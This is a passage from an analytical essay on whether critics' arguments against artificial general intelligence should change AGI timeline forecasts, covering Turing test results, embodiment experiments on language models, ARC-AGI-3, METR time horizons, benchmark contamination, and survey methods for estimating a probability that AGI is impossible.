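On the usual reading of the Turing test, a computer has passed it, so the subtitle of Landgrebe and Smith's 2019 paper was wrong. They have a partial answer, because they didn't consider the test as Turing described it a useful criterion for AGI. They cared about fluent, open-ended dialogue, and fifteen minutes of small talk requires little of that.

To turn this into a prediction, they would need to say how long the conversation must last, who should judge it and what score counts as a pass. If a machine can only keep up the imitation for a while, interrogators should do better in longer conversations. The evidence on this is mixed. LLaMa did no worse in 15-minute games than in five-minute ones, although among the five-minute games, interrogators did better against it in those that ran longer. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but they are different models, so the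 extra time may not be the reason. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people could tell human group discussions from generated ones 61% of the time, and longer discussions were not significantly easier. But Rahimov and colleagues cite a test with no time limit in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, 97% of the time.

A much better test of what Landgrebe and Smith believe would be a month of daily messages with a current model, judged by people with experience of spotting AI and a good reason to try. Their claim about conversation would be hard to defend if the judges still did no better than chance, while a better score would mean only that this model hadn't refuted it.

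University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) reports their other prediction, that nobody can engineer a machine to rival the cognitive performance of a crow. This is in some ways the better prediction, because testing it doesn't depend on fooling anyone. Crows can drop stones into a tube of water until floating food comes within reach, and remember where they have hidden things. Researchers could give a machine and some crows the same set of problems, all new to both, and count how many each solved.

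To test whether a machine can match a crow, people who disagree about AI would first have to agree on what "cognitive" covers. A robot might work out that it needs a stone but then drop it, and Landgrebe and Smith may or may not count that as a cognitive failure. A simulated aviary would avoid this problem, but they could object that a simulation contains only what its programmers put there. The two sides would also have to decide whether the machine must match an average crow on every problem or only on the set as a whole. Until they settle these details, both sides could take the same result as support for their view.

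### The optimists' record

In 1955 four researchers, including Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Ten people would spend two months trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. The four researchers predicted "a significant advance" on one or more of these goals.

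Armstrong and colleagues find the proposal careful and well informed, written by the nearest thing to experts that existed, but very wrong. All the tasks turned out to be much harder than these experts had expected. The proposal also depended on an unstated assumption that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary, because one of the leading computers of the day, the IBM 701, had only 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes.

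The verdict is a little harsh if we hold the optimists to the standard we used for the critics. The proposal had the modest aim of a significant advance on one problem, and it didn't promise human-level AI by September. Its larger conjecture, that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it, had no date. Language models now use language well, but nobody first wrote such a description of language use, so their success doesn't really confirm the conjecture.

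In a 1957 talk, published the next year with Allen Newell as co-author, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In 1965, the year of Dreyfus's RAND paper, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still cannot, more than forty years after his deadline. Although Simon was the expert, Dreyfus was a much better guide for anyone planning in 1965 for the next two decades.

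More recent optimistic predictions have also been wrong. In 2020, Elon Musk predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, according to the University at Buffalo. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions from 1950 to 2012 of when AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made, and experts' dates varied as much as non-experts'.

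Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who forecasts by extending trends in computing, did better. In 1999 he made predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and his co-authors split into 172 statements and gave to nine volunteers to assess. They rated the statements "true" or "weakly true" 42% of the time, which is respectable for such specific claims. But he scored 102 out of 108 in a review he had commissioned.

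### Who moved the goalposts?

Optimists often complain that critics name a test, see a machine pass it, and then say the test never mattered. The complaint has some merit. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review comparing brains with artificial networks, notes that once machines reached human performance in a domain, people began asking different questions about how human the machines were.

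But a critic has moved the goalposts only if she once accepted the test, and Searle never did. He assumed in 1980 that the machine would pass, so anyone who cites the 73% figure against him has misunderstood him. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* also rejects the test from the start. It argues that we accept any human being as a thinking being on sight, not because of how they answer questions. That view implies nothing about chat transcripts, so no transcript could count against it. Dreyfus and Landgrebe are more open to refutation because they predicted that computers would fail at things computers have since done.

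Sometimes changing the test is also the right response. Many people once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess at the highest level. Deep Blue did it by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and it could do nothing else. Optimists as well as critics had to learn that playing chess well did not require general intelligence. It would have been unreasonable for either side to insist in 1997 that AGI had arrived because somebody had once proposed chess as the test.

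The Turing test may be changing in the same way, though it could be revised without end. Rahimov and colleagues want to keep the test and make it harder, which is reasonable if they fix the new rules before the next machine takes it. But their "Ultimate Turing Test" adds images, speech, emotional intelligence, original art, programming and eventually physical environments. That list is so open-ended that a critic could always find something the machine hadn't yet done.

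The opposite charge, that optimists claim success on tests their critics never accepted, is also partly fair. It applies to people who treat a pass as proof that a machine thinks, but not to Jones and Bergen, who say that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. The Hedgehog Review (2021) quotes the technologist Jaron Lanier's warning that when a machine seems smart, you can't tell whether it has improved or you have lowered your standards. The ELIZA results suggest that some people do lower their standards. But that doesn't explain well the difference between ELIZA's 23% and GPT-4.5's 73%, because the same interrogators judged both.

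Both complaints would mostly disappear if the two sides wrote down beforehand what each would concede, even if Searle's list would be empty.

### Waiting for "never"

A single success would disprove a prediction that no machine will ever do something, but no number of failures would prove it, because the next machine might succeed. Smith told the University at Buffalo that AGI is impossible even in principle. If there is still no AGI in 2100, people will have more reason to believe him, but they still won't have proof.

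How much more depends on when they would have expected AGI if it were possible. Let p be the probability someone gives to "never" today, and F the chance that AGI would have arrived by a certain date if it is ever going to arrive. If the date passes without AGI, the probability of "never" becomes:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − F))

Suppose p is 20%. If she thought AGI had an even chance of coming by 2050, if it ever comes, then reaching 2050 without it would raise her figure only to 33%. If F reaches 90% by 2100 and AGI still hasn't come, her figure would be 71%. It would reach 100% only if she had been certain that AGI would come by then if at all.

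We believe perpetual motion machines are impossible because the law that rules them out also correctly predicts many other things, not just because we have waited a long time for one. Landgrebe and Smith draw the comparison with perpetual motion themselves, so we can fairly ask what else their theory has predicted. Landgrebe's refusal to build chatbots rested on one such prediction, and that prediction's failure should make us somewhat less confident in the others.

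Optimists who give no date are equally safe, because no delay can disprove "AGI will arrive eventually", though a single machine could prove it. A dated forecast can be proved wrong, and critics can make one too. For example, someone who thinks that only a being with something at stake can manage long, untidy work could predict that by the end of 2030 no AI system will have run an ordinary shop at a profit for a year without human help. Her view of the mind might still be right if that prediction failed, but forecasters would at least know what she expects to happen.

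## What do experiments with bodiless systems show?

Language models have no bodies, so researchers can use them to test some of the critics' claims. The easiest to test is the developmental claim that a mind gets its concepts from sensing and moving. If that is true of machines, a model trained on text should do well on questions about whether people like lemons, and less well on questions about how a lemon smells or how people squeeze one.

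### Rating words

Psychologists have collected large sets of ratings in which people say, for example, how pleasant a word is or how much they experience its meaning through smell. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They compared the models' ratings with people's for about 4,442 words on 18 features. Seven features, such as pleasantness and size, didn't concern a particular sense. Six were sensory (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body), and five concerned movements of the hands, feet, mouth, head and torso.

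To compare a model with people, they put the words in order by each set of ratings and calculated a rank correlation. When no two words tie, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

n is the number of words, and dᵢ is the difference between word i's rank in the model's order and its rank in the human order. The score is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. GPT-4 scored 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions.

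A score below 1 isn't necessarily a failure, because people disagree with each other too. Xu and her co-authors therefore also asked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. The table counts the comparisons in which they found no evidence that it did:

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | The other three models together |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
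| Sensory | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The differences between rows fit the developmental claim quite well, since the models did worst where the body matters most. The differences between columns fit it less well, because all six successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's, and GPT-4 had no more of a body than the other models. For touch, sight and hand movements, GPT-4 even agreed with individual people more than they agreed with each other, probably because its answers were close to the average opinion.

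The test also measures only a model's information about human experience. When the researchers first asked how much the model experienced a word through its senses, they kept getting the reply that it had no biological body, so they changed the question to how much human beings experience the word. A critic who says that the model has no experience of its own can therefore accept every rating in the table.

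The models did worst on movement, and Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. People may seldom put their movements into words, in which case the models lack data. Or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved, in which case the models would need a body. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

### Did pictures help?

According to the same paper, OpenAI and Google trained GPT-4 and Gemini on images as well as text, but trained GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone. The newer models improved most on the features that people associate most closely with sight, as expected if images helped. The strength of that association accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. Ratings for touch also improved, although the training included no tactile data.

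This suggests that recorded images can supply some of what a body would. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and the companies have published too little about training to isolate the effect of images. It is also unclear whether the GPT-4 version Xu's team tested was trained on images at all. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, used a version from June 2023, within weeks of the one Xu's team tested, and describes it as trained only on text. Xu's team also found that DeepSeek-V3, a language model without image input, did about as well as GPT-4, so more or better text may bring some of the same improvement.

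Direct training on human ratings also works, up to a point. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, began with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. Its ratings for sight were its worst, with a correlation of −0.08, so access to images clearly doesn't guarantee human-like answers about seeing. They then trained copies of it on people's ratings and measured how closely each copy's pattern of similarities between words matched the human pattern:

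| Training | Match on English words | Match on Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Training on the Dutch ratings, which covered only the senses, also raised the model's match with human ratings of movement in English, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model had therefore learned more than a list of answers. But another copy, trained on sensory material in a question-and-answer format, improved very little at giving ratings, so some of the large gains may come from learning how people use a rating scale.

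Training on people's ratings of 2,358 English words removed much of the gap between model and human ratings, which weakens any argument that treats poor ratings as a sign that a model needs a body. A defender of embodiment can reply that ratings are a poor measure of what bodies contribute. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which studied abstract concepts, lends that reply some support. When models had to produce their own answers freely, no model's answers correlated with people's above 0.37, against a human ceiling above 0.9. The models came closer to people when they only had to give ratings, and larger models did better.

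Unusual metaphors are another weakness. The University of Southern California's Chan division reports that ChatGPT failed more often than people to interpret phrases such as "the meeting made him burgundy". A performance objection could start from such failures, but it would need to explain why a body would prevent them, since most people have never literally turned burgundy in a meeting either.

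### People who have never seen a colour

Studies of people blind from birth show that the philosopher John Locke underestimated them. He thought that a blind man could learn to say that marigolds are yellow while supposing that yellow was a texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) reports an experiment in which 20 blind people and two groups of sighted people judged animals' appearance from their names. In one task they sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

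Blind and sighted participants agreed less about animals' colour than about their texture or shape. Their sortings correlated at 0.35 for colour, 0.77 for texture and 0.81 for shape. If blind people mainly remembered what others tell them, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people describe it most easily. On an index of how consistently sighted people named each feature, colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. The blind participants seem to have worked out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For instance, they gave bats the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. This would explain the weaker agreement on colour, since knowing that an animal is a mammal tells you little about its colour.

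Inference of this kind leaves gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* points out that blind and sighted participants in the animal study both judged elephants larger than bears, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, looked at what people understand about colour beyond isolated facts. According to Barratt's (2021) summary, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, whereas nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two stop signs to match in colour and two books not to. They also made similar judgements about objects nobody had seen or described before, such as a green gem used for power on an imaginary island.

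Hauptman's team put a similar task to 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and GPT-4. They had to say how many colours each of 60 objects would probably have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, which has many colours to appeal to children, and an instruction manual, which doesn't need them. The correlations were:

| Groups compared | All objects | Difference within each pair |
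|---|---|---|
| Sighted and other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people and GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people and GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

All three groups gave more colours to the objects whose purpose called for them. Hauptman and colleagues still conclude that people and GPT-4 learn from language in different ways, partly because the last figure in the table could be due to chance. With only 30 pairs, that result is weak evidence that they learn differently.

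The studies of blind people are evidence that a person can know much about what a sense reveals without having that sense. They don't show that someone could do without all the senses, because the blind participants could still touch a cat, hear a crow and walk round a room. They had also learned what they knew from far less language than a model gets. Xu's team cites an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Bodies may therefore make learning much more efficient even if they aren't necessary for it.

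### Borrowed bodies

When the researchers asked GPT-4 about the colours of an instruction manual, its explanation began "Most I've seen". GPT-4 had not looked at a manual, but the people who wrote its training text had. They had also bitten lemons, burned their hands and carried sofas upstairs, and they wrote down much of what they learned. We might call a model's use of their physical experience "borrowed embodiment".

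Experiments with bodiless systems are hard to interpret because the models learn from text written by people with bodies. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a comment on Xu's study, ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language and whether anyone can separate the two. If a model knows that lemons are sour, it didn't need a tongue to learn this, but the knowledge might not exist in a world without tongues. When a model doesn't know something, the reason may be that nobody wrote it down.

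Timeline forecasts can count abilities that a system borrows from human writing, because developers can go on using that writing and none of the usual definitions of AGI requires a system to discover the taste of lemons unaided. Borrowing becomes a problem when a system has to deal with something that people haven't described, such as a new material or the inside of a particular family's kitchen cupboard. Tests with unfamiliar things are therefore more informative than ratings of familiar words.

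### Odd tools and strange kitchens

*MacGyver: Are Large Language Models Creative Problem Solvers?* (Tian et al., 2023) introduced the best-known test of improvised tool use for language models. The test has more than 1,600 problems that call for unusual uses of everyday objects. People did well on familiar kinds of problem but badly on those that needed specialist knowledge. Models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions.

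These results bear on the claim that no algorithm can find new affordances. The models did suggest unusual uses for objects, and their typical mistake was to suggest uses that wouldn't work. That looks more like poor physical knowledge than an inability to go beyond a fixed list of uses. But the models date from 2023, so the results are out of date. The problems were also generated automatically, so they may contain fewer surprises than real situations do. And a judge can rate a written plan as feasible even if it would fail in practice.

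Robots have to carry out their plans. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model it had tested on robots in homes that were not in the training data. The robots did jobs such as tidying a bedroom and putting dishes in a sink. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots doing household work, along with data from other robots and the internet. As the company increased the number of places in the training data to around 100, performance in new places approached that of a model trained in the test homes.

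This evidence suggests that much of the robot's difficulty in unfamiliar kitchens came from having seen too few kitchens. But a company's test of its own robot on a few kinds of chore is a limited basis for optimism about all physical work. The test also can't show whether a system needs a body to think, because every system tested had one. It is evidence against the idea that a machine needs a living body to cope with an unfamiliar room.

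### Games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that tests of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills, not how many it already has. As Bakshi notes, Chollet built a set of puzzles called ARC to measure this. Its latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games on a grid. The player has to work out the rules and the aim of each game by trying things.

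People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take, so a system that wins with many wasted actions gets a low score. In the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system at the March launch scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference was in the harness, the software that shows the model the game, stores what has happened and passes on its moves. The 62.7% score, which the foundation uses to compare models, comes from a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models. The 99.9% score comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

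Which number to use depends on the question. The lower one is better for judging how much Astra improves on Opus 5. But an AGI forecast is about what a whole system can do, including its memory aids, just as people use notes, so the 99.9% is relevant there. The gap between the numbers also suggests that many of the remaining failures under the standard harness came from losing track of information, which engineers could fix without giving the model a body or anything to care about.

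The result counts against the prediction that machines couldn't handle situations they had not met before. It counts less against Landgrebe and Smith's considered view about a changing world, because a new grid game is unfamiliar in a different way from a landlord who changes his mind about the lease. Each game has fixed rules and a definite end, and developers know the general format, so they can train on similar games.

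### Long tasks

Critics who think that only a being with something at stake will persist with long work might look instead to METR's measurements. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures on software tasks:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human working time, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave horizons of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

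METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If a model completes nearly everything, a horizon of 20 hours fits the data about as well as one of 200. The latest model's horizon is beyond the range these tasks can reliably measure, so a critic can't cite the ceiling as a sign that progress has stopped.

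But the tasks are long only in that they take people a long time. Most are self-contained programming tasks with a fixed aim and a checkable result. Success on them refutes the claim that a machine without a stake in the outcome can't keep working towards a distant goal. It is much weaker evidence about the work the critics had in mind, a large part of which is noticing that the goal has changed.

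### Can the scores be trusted?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark results are poor evidence because test questions leak into training data and many tests are faulty. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which the best systems had scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on it. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working programs. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests the solutions were in their training data.

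A leaked solution raises a model's score, while a test that rejects working programs lowers it. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the set. If none of them could be solved fairly, an excellent programmer would score about 84%, and a much higher score from a model would be a reason to suspect a leak. The audit doesn't show whether the published scores were too high or too low overall, but it does show that small differences near the top meant very little.

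Landgrebe and Smith add that leading models scored only about 23% at launch on SWE-bench Pro, a successor designed to limit leaks, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older set. They acknowledge that the new problems are longer and harder, so leaks explain at most part of the drop. Measuring that part would require testing models on leaked and fresh problems of the same difficulty.

Their evidence about other tests is more direct. Researchers hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in. Some commercial models could, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. On Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes for the better of two answers, some companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best result. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects leaks of test questions in all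 cases. Landgrebe and Smith are probably right to conclude that leaks can rarely be ruled out.

Leaked answers don't show that the abilities are missing, and researchers can test for them with problems whose answers weren't available to leak. When OpenAI's model disproved the geometry conjecture in May 2026, there was no published disproof for it to remember. ARC-AGI-3 keeps its test games unpublished, and scores on them still rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months. Training on similar games may explain some of that rise, but remembered answers can't explain much of it.

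Models don't always do well on new problems. Bakshi describes studies of whether models can work out what people believe or intend. In one, GPT-4 models matched or beat people on most of a standard set of tests. In another, models did substantially worse when researchers reworded the questions to trip them up. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to results on new or reworded problems than on old ones, and be wary of a high score that nobody has tried to reproduce with such problems.

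Landgrebe and Smith also say that programs written by language models contain so many errors that they raise maintenance costs and too often cause outages, and they cite Amazon's outages in March 2026. Outages at one company in one month don't give us an error rate, and programs written by people cause outages too. In a footnote, they accept that language models are very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. This concedes quite a lot about capability and leaves them defending the claim that the reviewer can't be replaced, which a trial on new projects could test.

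### A body or more data?

None of these experiments separates the effects of lacking a body from those of lacking data, because systems with more access to the physical world also had different data. A 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests a way to separate the two. They put pairs of kittens inside a striped drum, where one kitten walked while an apparatus carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens learned to guide their paws by sight, but the carried kittens learned this only once they could walk around too.

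An equivalent test for machines could start with three copies of one model. The first controls a robot that handles objects. The second receives everything the robot records, including images, forces and movements, but doesn't control it. The third has no robot but can send a technician experiments to run, and it receives recordings of the results. All three get the same amount of data.

The objects would have to be new, with properties that nobody had written about, so that the copies couldn't rely on what people with bodies had already described. Examples are a hinge that locks when it is warm or a cloth that grips only when folded twice. The copies should be tested on their plans for using these objects, such as how to hold a door open on a hot day, and an experienced operator should carry the plans out. Otherwise the copies without a robot might fail only because they had no practice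 in using a hand.

The experimenters would then repeat the training with ten times as much data, and ten times as much again. As a rough model, the share of plans that fail after N units of data is:

E(N) = E∞ + a × N^(−b)

E∞ is the failure rate that would remain however much data a copy received, while a and b describe how quickly it approaches that floor. These invented figures show what each hypothesis predicts:

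| Amount of data | Copy with the robot | Passive copy, if it needs more data | Passive copy, if it needs a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| 100 | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% | 10% | 27.5% |

The two hypotheses predict the same result with the smallest amount of data. With more data, one predicts that the passive copy will catch up, and the other predicts that it will level off at about 25%. Most studies make only a single comparison between a system with a body and one without, which can't show which hypothesis is right.

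The third copy, which has a technician, is included because controlling a robot also lets a system choose what to find out. If the passive copy levels off but the third doesn't, the passive copy needed a way to run experiments rather than a body. Developers could quite easily provide a way to run experiments.

The floor is an estimate, and a sceptic could always say that the curve would bend with even more data. An enactivist who thinks only a living body counts would object that none of the three copies has one. But if the experimenters also tested people who had spent a few hours with the objects, she could predict that all three copies, including the one with the robot, would level off well short of the people's performance.

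## How far should such an objection move a timeline?

A forecaster who finds one of these objections fairly convincing doesn't have to choose between keeping her timeline and abandoning it. She can give a probability, q, that a barrier exists, meaning that some fact about minds will keep computers from ever meeting her definition of AGI. If F(t) is the chance of AGI by date t when there is no barrier, her forecast becomes:

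P(t) = (1 − q) × F(t)

As an illustration, suppose that F is 25% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 75% by 2045, and rises steadily in between. Different values of q then give these forecasts:

| q | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 2035 |
| 10% | 22.5% | 45% | 67.5% | about 2037 |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% | about 2040 |
| 33% | 17% | 33% | 50% | about 2045 |
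| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | none |

The median is the year when F reaches 0.5 ÷ (1 − q). If q is 20%, F must reach 62.5%, which is halfway between its values for 2035 and 2045. If q is above 50%, P never reaches 50%, so the forecast has no median. The same is true if q is exactly 50%, unless AGI is certain to come when nothing blocks it, but the forecast still gives AGI a one in eight chance by 2030.

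The median therefore overstates the effect of a modest doubt for anyone planning a few years ahead. A government preparing for 2030 would hardly change its plans because the probability had fallen from 25% to 20%. But q also limits how high the forecast can go, however fast engineering advances. If automated research brought F to 100% by 2032, a forecaster with q at 20% should still go no higher than 80%.

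Some barriers would only cause a delay. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports a survey in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing systems was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They doubted one route, so someone who agrees with them should make her dates later but should not set q at 76%. For example, suppose a barrier to present methods would delay AGI by ten years. The 20% of the forecast assigned to that barrier then follows F ten years late, and the figure for 2045 is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%, instead of 60%.

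The formula also counts a doubt twice if F already includes it. A forecaster who extends a trend has usually left out the chance of a barrier and needs to add it, but an average of expert opinion may already include answers from people who think AGI is impossible.

### Changing q after a test

Consider again the prediction that no AI system will have run a shop profitably for a year by the end of 2030. The forecaster thinks a success has a 60% chance if there is no barrier. If there is one, she gives it 5%, because the machine might have an unusually easy year. After a success, her new q would be:

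0.05 × q ÷ (0.05 × q + 0.60 × (1 − q))

Starting from 20%, this is 1% ÷ (1% + 48%), or about 2%, and her median returns almost to 2035. After a failure it is 19% ÷ (19% + 32%), or about 37%, and her median moves beyond 2045. She should probably shift F later too, because slow progress is the other likely explanation for a failure.

The size of her update depends mostly on the 5%, which she can justify only if the critic's barrier really would stop a machine from running a shop. Suppose her 20% was made up of 12% for a barrier of that kind and 8% for one that affects only original science. A success would cut the 12% to about 1% but raise the 8% to about 9%, because a barrier to original science wouldn't make success with a shop any less likely. Her total would fall only to 10%. She can therefore learn much more from the result if the critic says exactly what the barrier blocks.

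If a status objection is right, a machine is just as likely to succeed as if it is wrong. If both chances are 60%, the probability that the objection is right stays at 12% ÷ (12% + 48%) = 20%, and no other performance would change it either. This 20% is the probability that machines lack minds, so it doesn't belong in the formula for P(t). Somebody who is 90% sure that Searle was right should not change her forecast of what machines can do.

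### The Forecasting Research Institute's other 20%

Published forecasts seldom include a q, although one well-known figure looks like one. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

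The other 20% covers the possibility that AGI is impossible, but also that it arrives after 2100, or never arrives because of a war or a lasting ban. Under the institute's definition, a system also wouldn't count if the company that built it kept it for itself instead of making it commercially available, or if it cost more than five times as much as the human labour it replaced. Panellists with status objections might also vote against a system that qualified. We can't tell from the answers how much of the 20% reflects the possibility that AGI is impossible.

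The year 2050 is also easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* criticised how it had presented an earlier question about what a panel would say, and the institute revised its text. A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. If a panel's median were 80% and its most doubtful tenth changed their answers from 50% to zero, the median would stay the same. Disagreement among experts is considerable. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between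 experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Answering "never"

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring q. In 2012 and 2013 they polled 170 experts about a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. For each of three probabilities, respondents chose the year when the chance of such a machine would reach it, or ticked a box marked "never". They had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which removes war from the reasons for ticking the box. Someone who ticks it at 90% thinks the chance will always stay below 90%, so her q is above 10%. The answers imply roughly this:

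| Probability asked about | Ticked "never" | Implied q |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 people (1.2%) | above 90% |
| 50% | 7 people (4.1%) | above 50% |
| 90% | 28 people (16.5%) | above 10% |

About one expert in six had substantial doubts, but very few thought such a machine was probably impossible. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This made little difference to the median date for a 50% chance, 2040, but more to the median date for a 90% chance, 2075. If they had counted the 28 people who answered "never" as later than everyone else, that second median would have moved to about the 60th percentile of the dates the others gave.

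Respondents' views about embodiment had surprisingly little effect on the dates they gave. About 35% chose embodied systems as one of the approaches that might contribute most, but Müller and Bostrom found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and their dates. One of the four groups polled came from a philosophy conference where Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker. That group's median date for a 50% chance was 2048, only eight years later than the median for people who had attended AGI conferences.

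The number of people who say "never" depends heavily on the wording. In the same poll, 17.8% chose the option that no method would ever contribute to building such a machine. Anyone certain of that should also have ticked "never" for a 10% chance, but only two people did. At a 2006 conference, 41% of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. "Every other aspect" could include feeling, so some of them may have been making a status objection. Müller and Bostrom asked about professions because talk of "human-level intelligence" provokes resistance.

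*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which respondents typed their answers. The researchers recorded "never" or "infinity" as 100 million years, whereas in 2022 they had used the latest year that anyone else gave. They then fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the probabilities for each date. The exact number hardly matters, as the researchers confirmed, because a curve that stays near zero for millions of years adds almost nothing to the average for 2050. If a fifth of respondents said "never" to everything, the overall average would be four fifths of the others' average, as in the formula with q at 20%.

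This method handles partial doubters less well, because every curve eventually reaches 100% and so can't represent a person who thinks AGI has an 85% chance of ever arriving. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the worst-fitting curves matched two of a person's answers and missed the third, always the one at 10% or 90%. Someone who answered "never" only at 90% could easily end up with a curve that makes AGI certain.

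Very few respondents typed "never". Adamczewski gives 457,000 years as the average raw answer for when machines would have a 90% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Each "never" counted as 100 million years, so at most about one respondent in 200 can have typed it. The average for a 50% chance was only 1,310 years, so nobody typed it there. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, one in six had ticked a "never" box. A decade of progress may explain part of the difference, but people are probably also more willing to tick "never" than to type it into a space for a number.

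Pooling matters too. Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies everyone's odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and takes the nth root for n people. Suppose nine people say 50% and a tenth is a sceptic:

| Sceptic's answer | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 50% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 45% | 50% | 33% |
| 0% | 45% | 50% | 0% |

With the last method, one person who is certain that AGI is impossible overrules the other nine. Adamczewski couldn't use it on the survey because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. The ordinary mean seems best for our purpose because it gives the sceptic a tenth of the weight, however sure she is.

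The way a survey question is asked can shift a timeline by much more than the five years that a q of 20% added in the example. The median for machines that could do every task was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues gave people probabilities and asked for dates, but 34 years away when they gave people dates and asked for probabilities.

### Setting q when philosophers disagree

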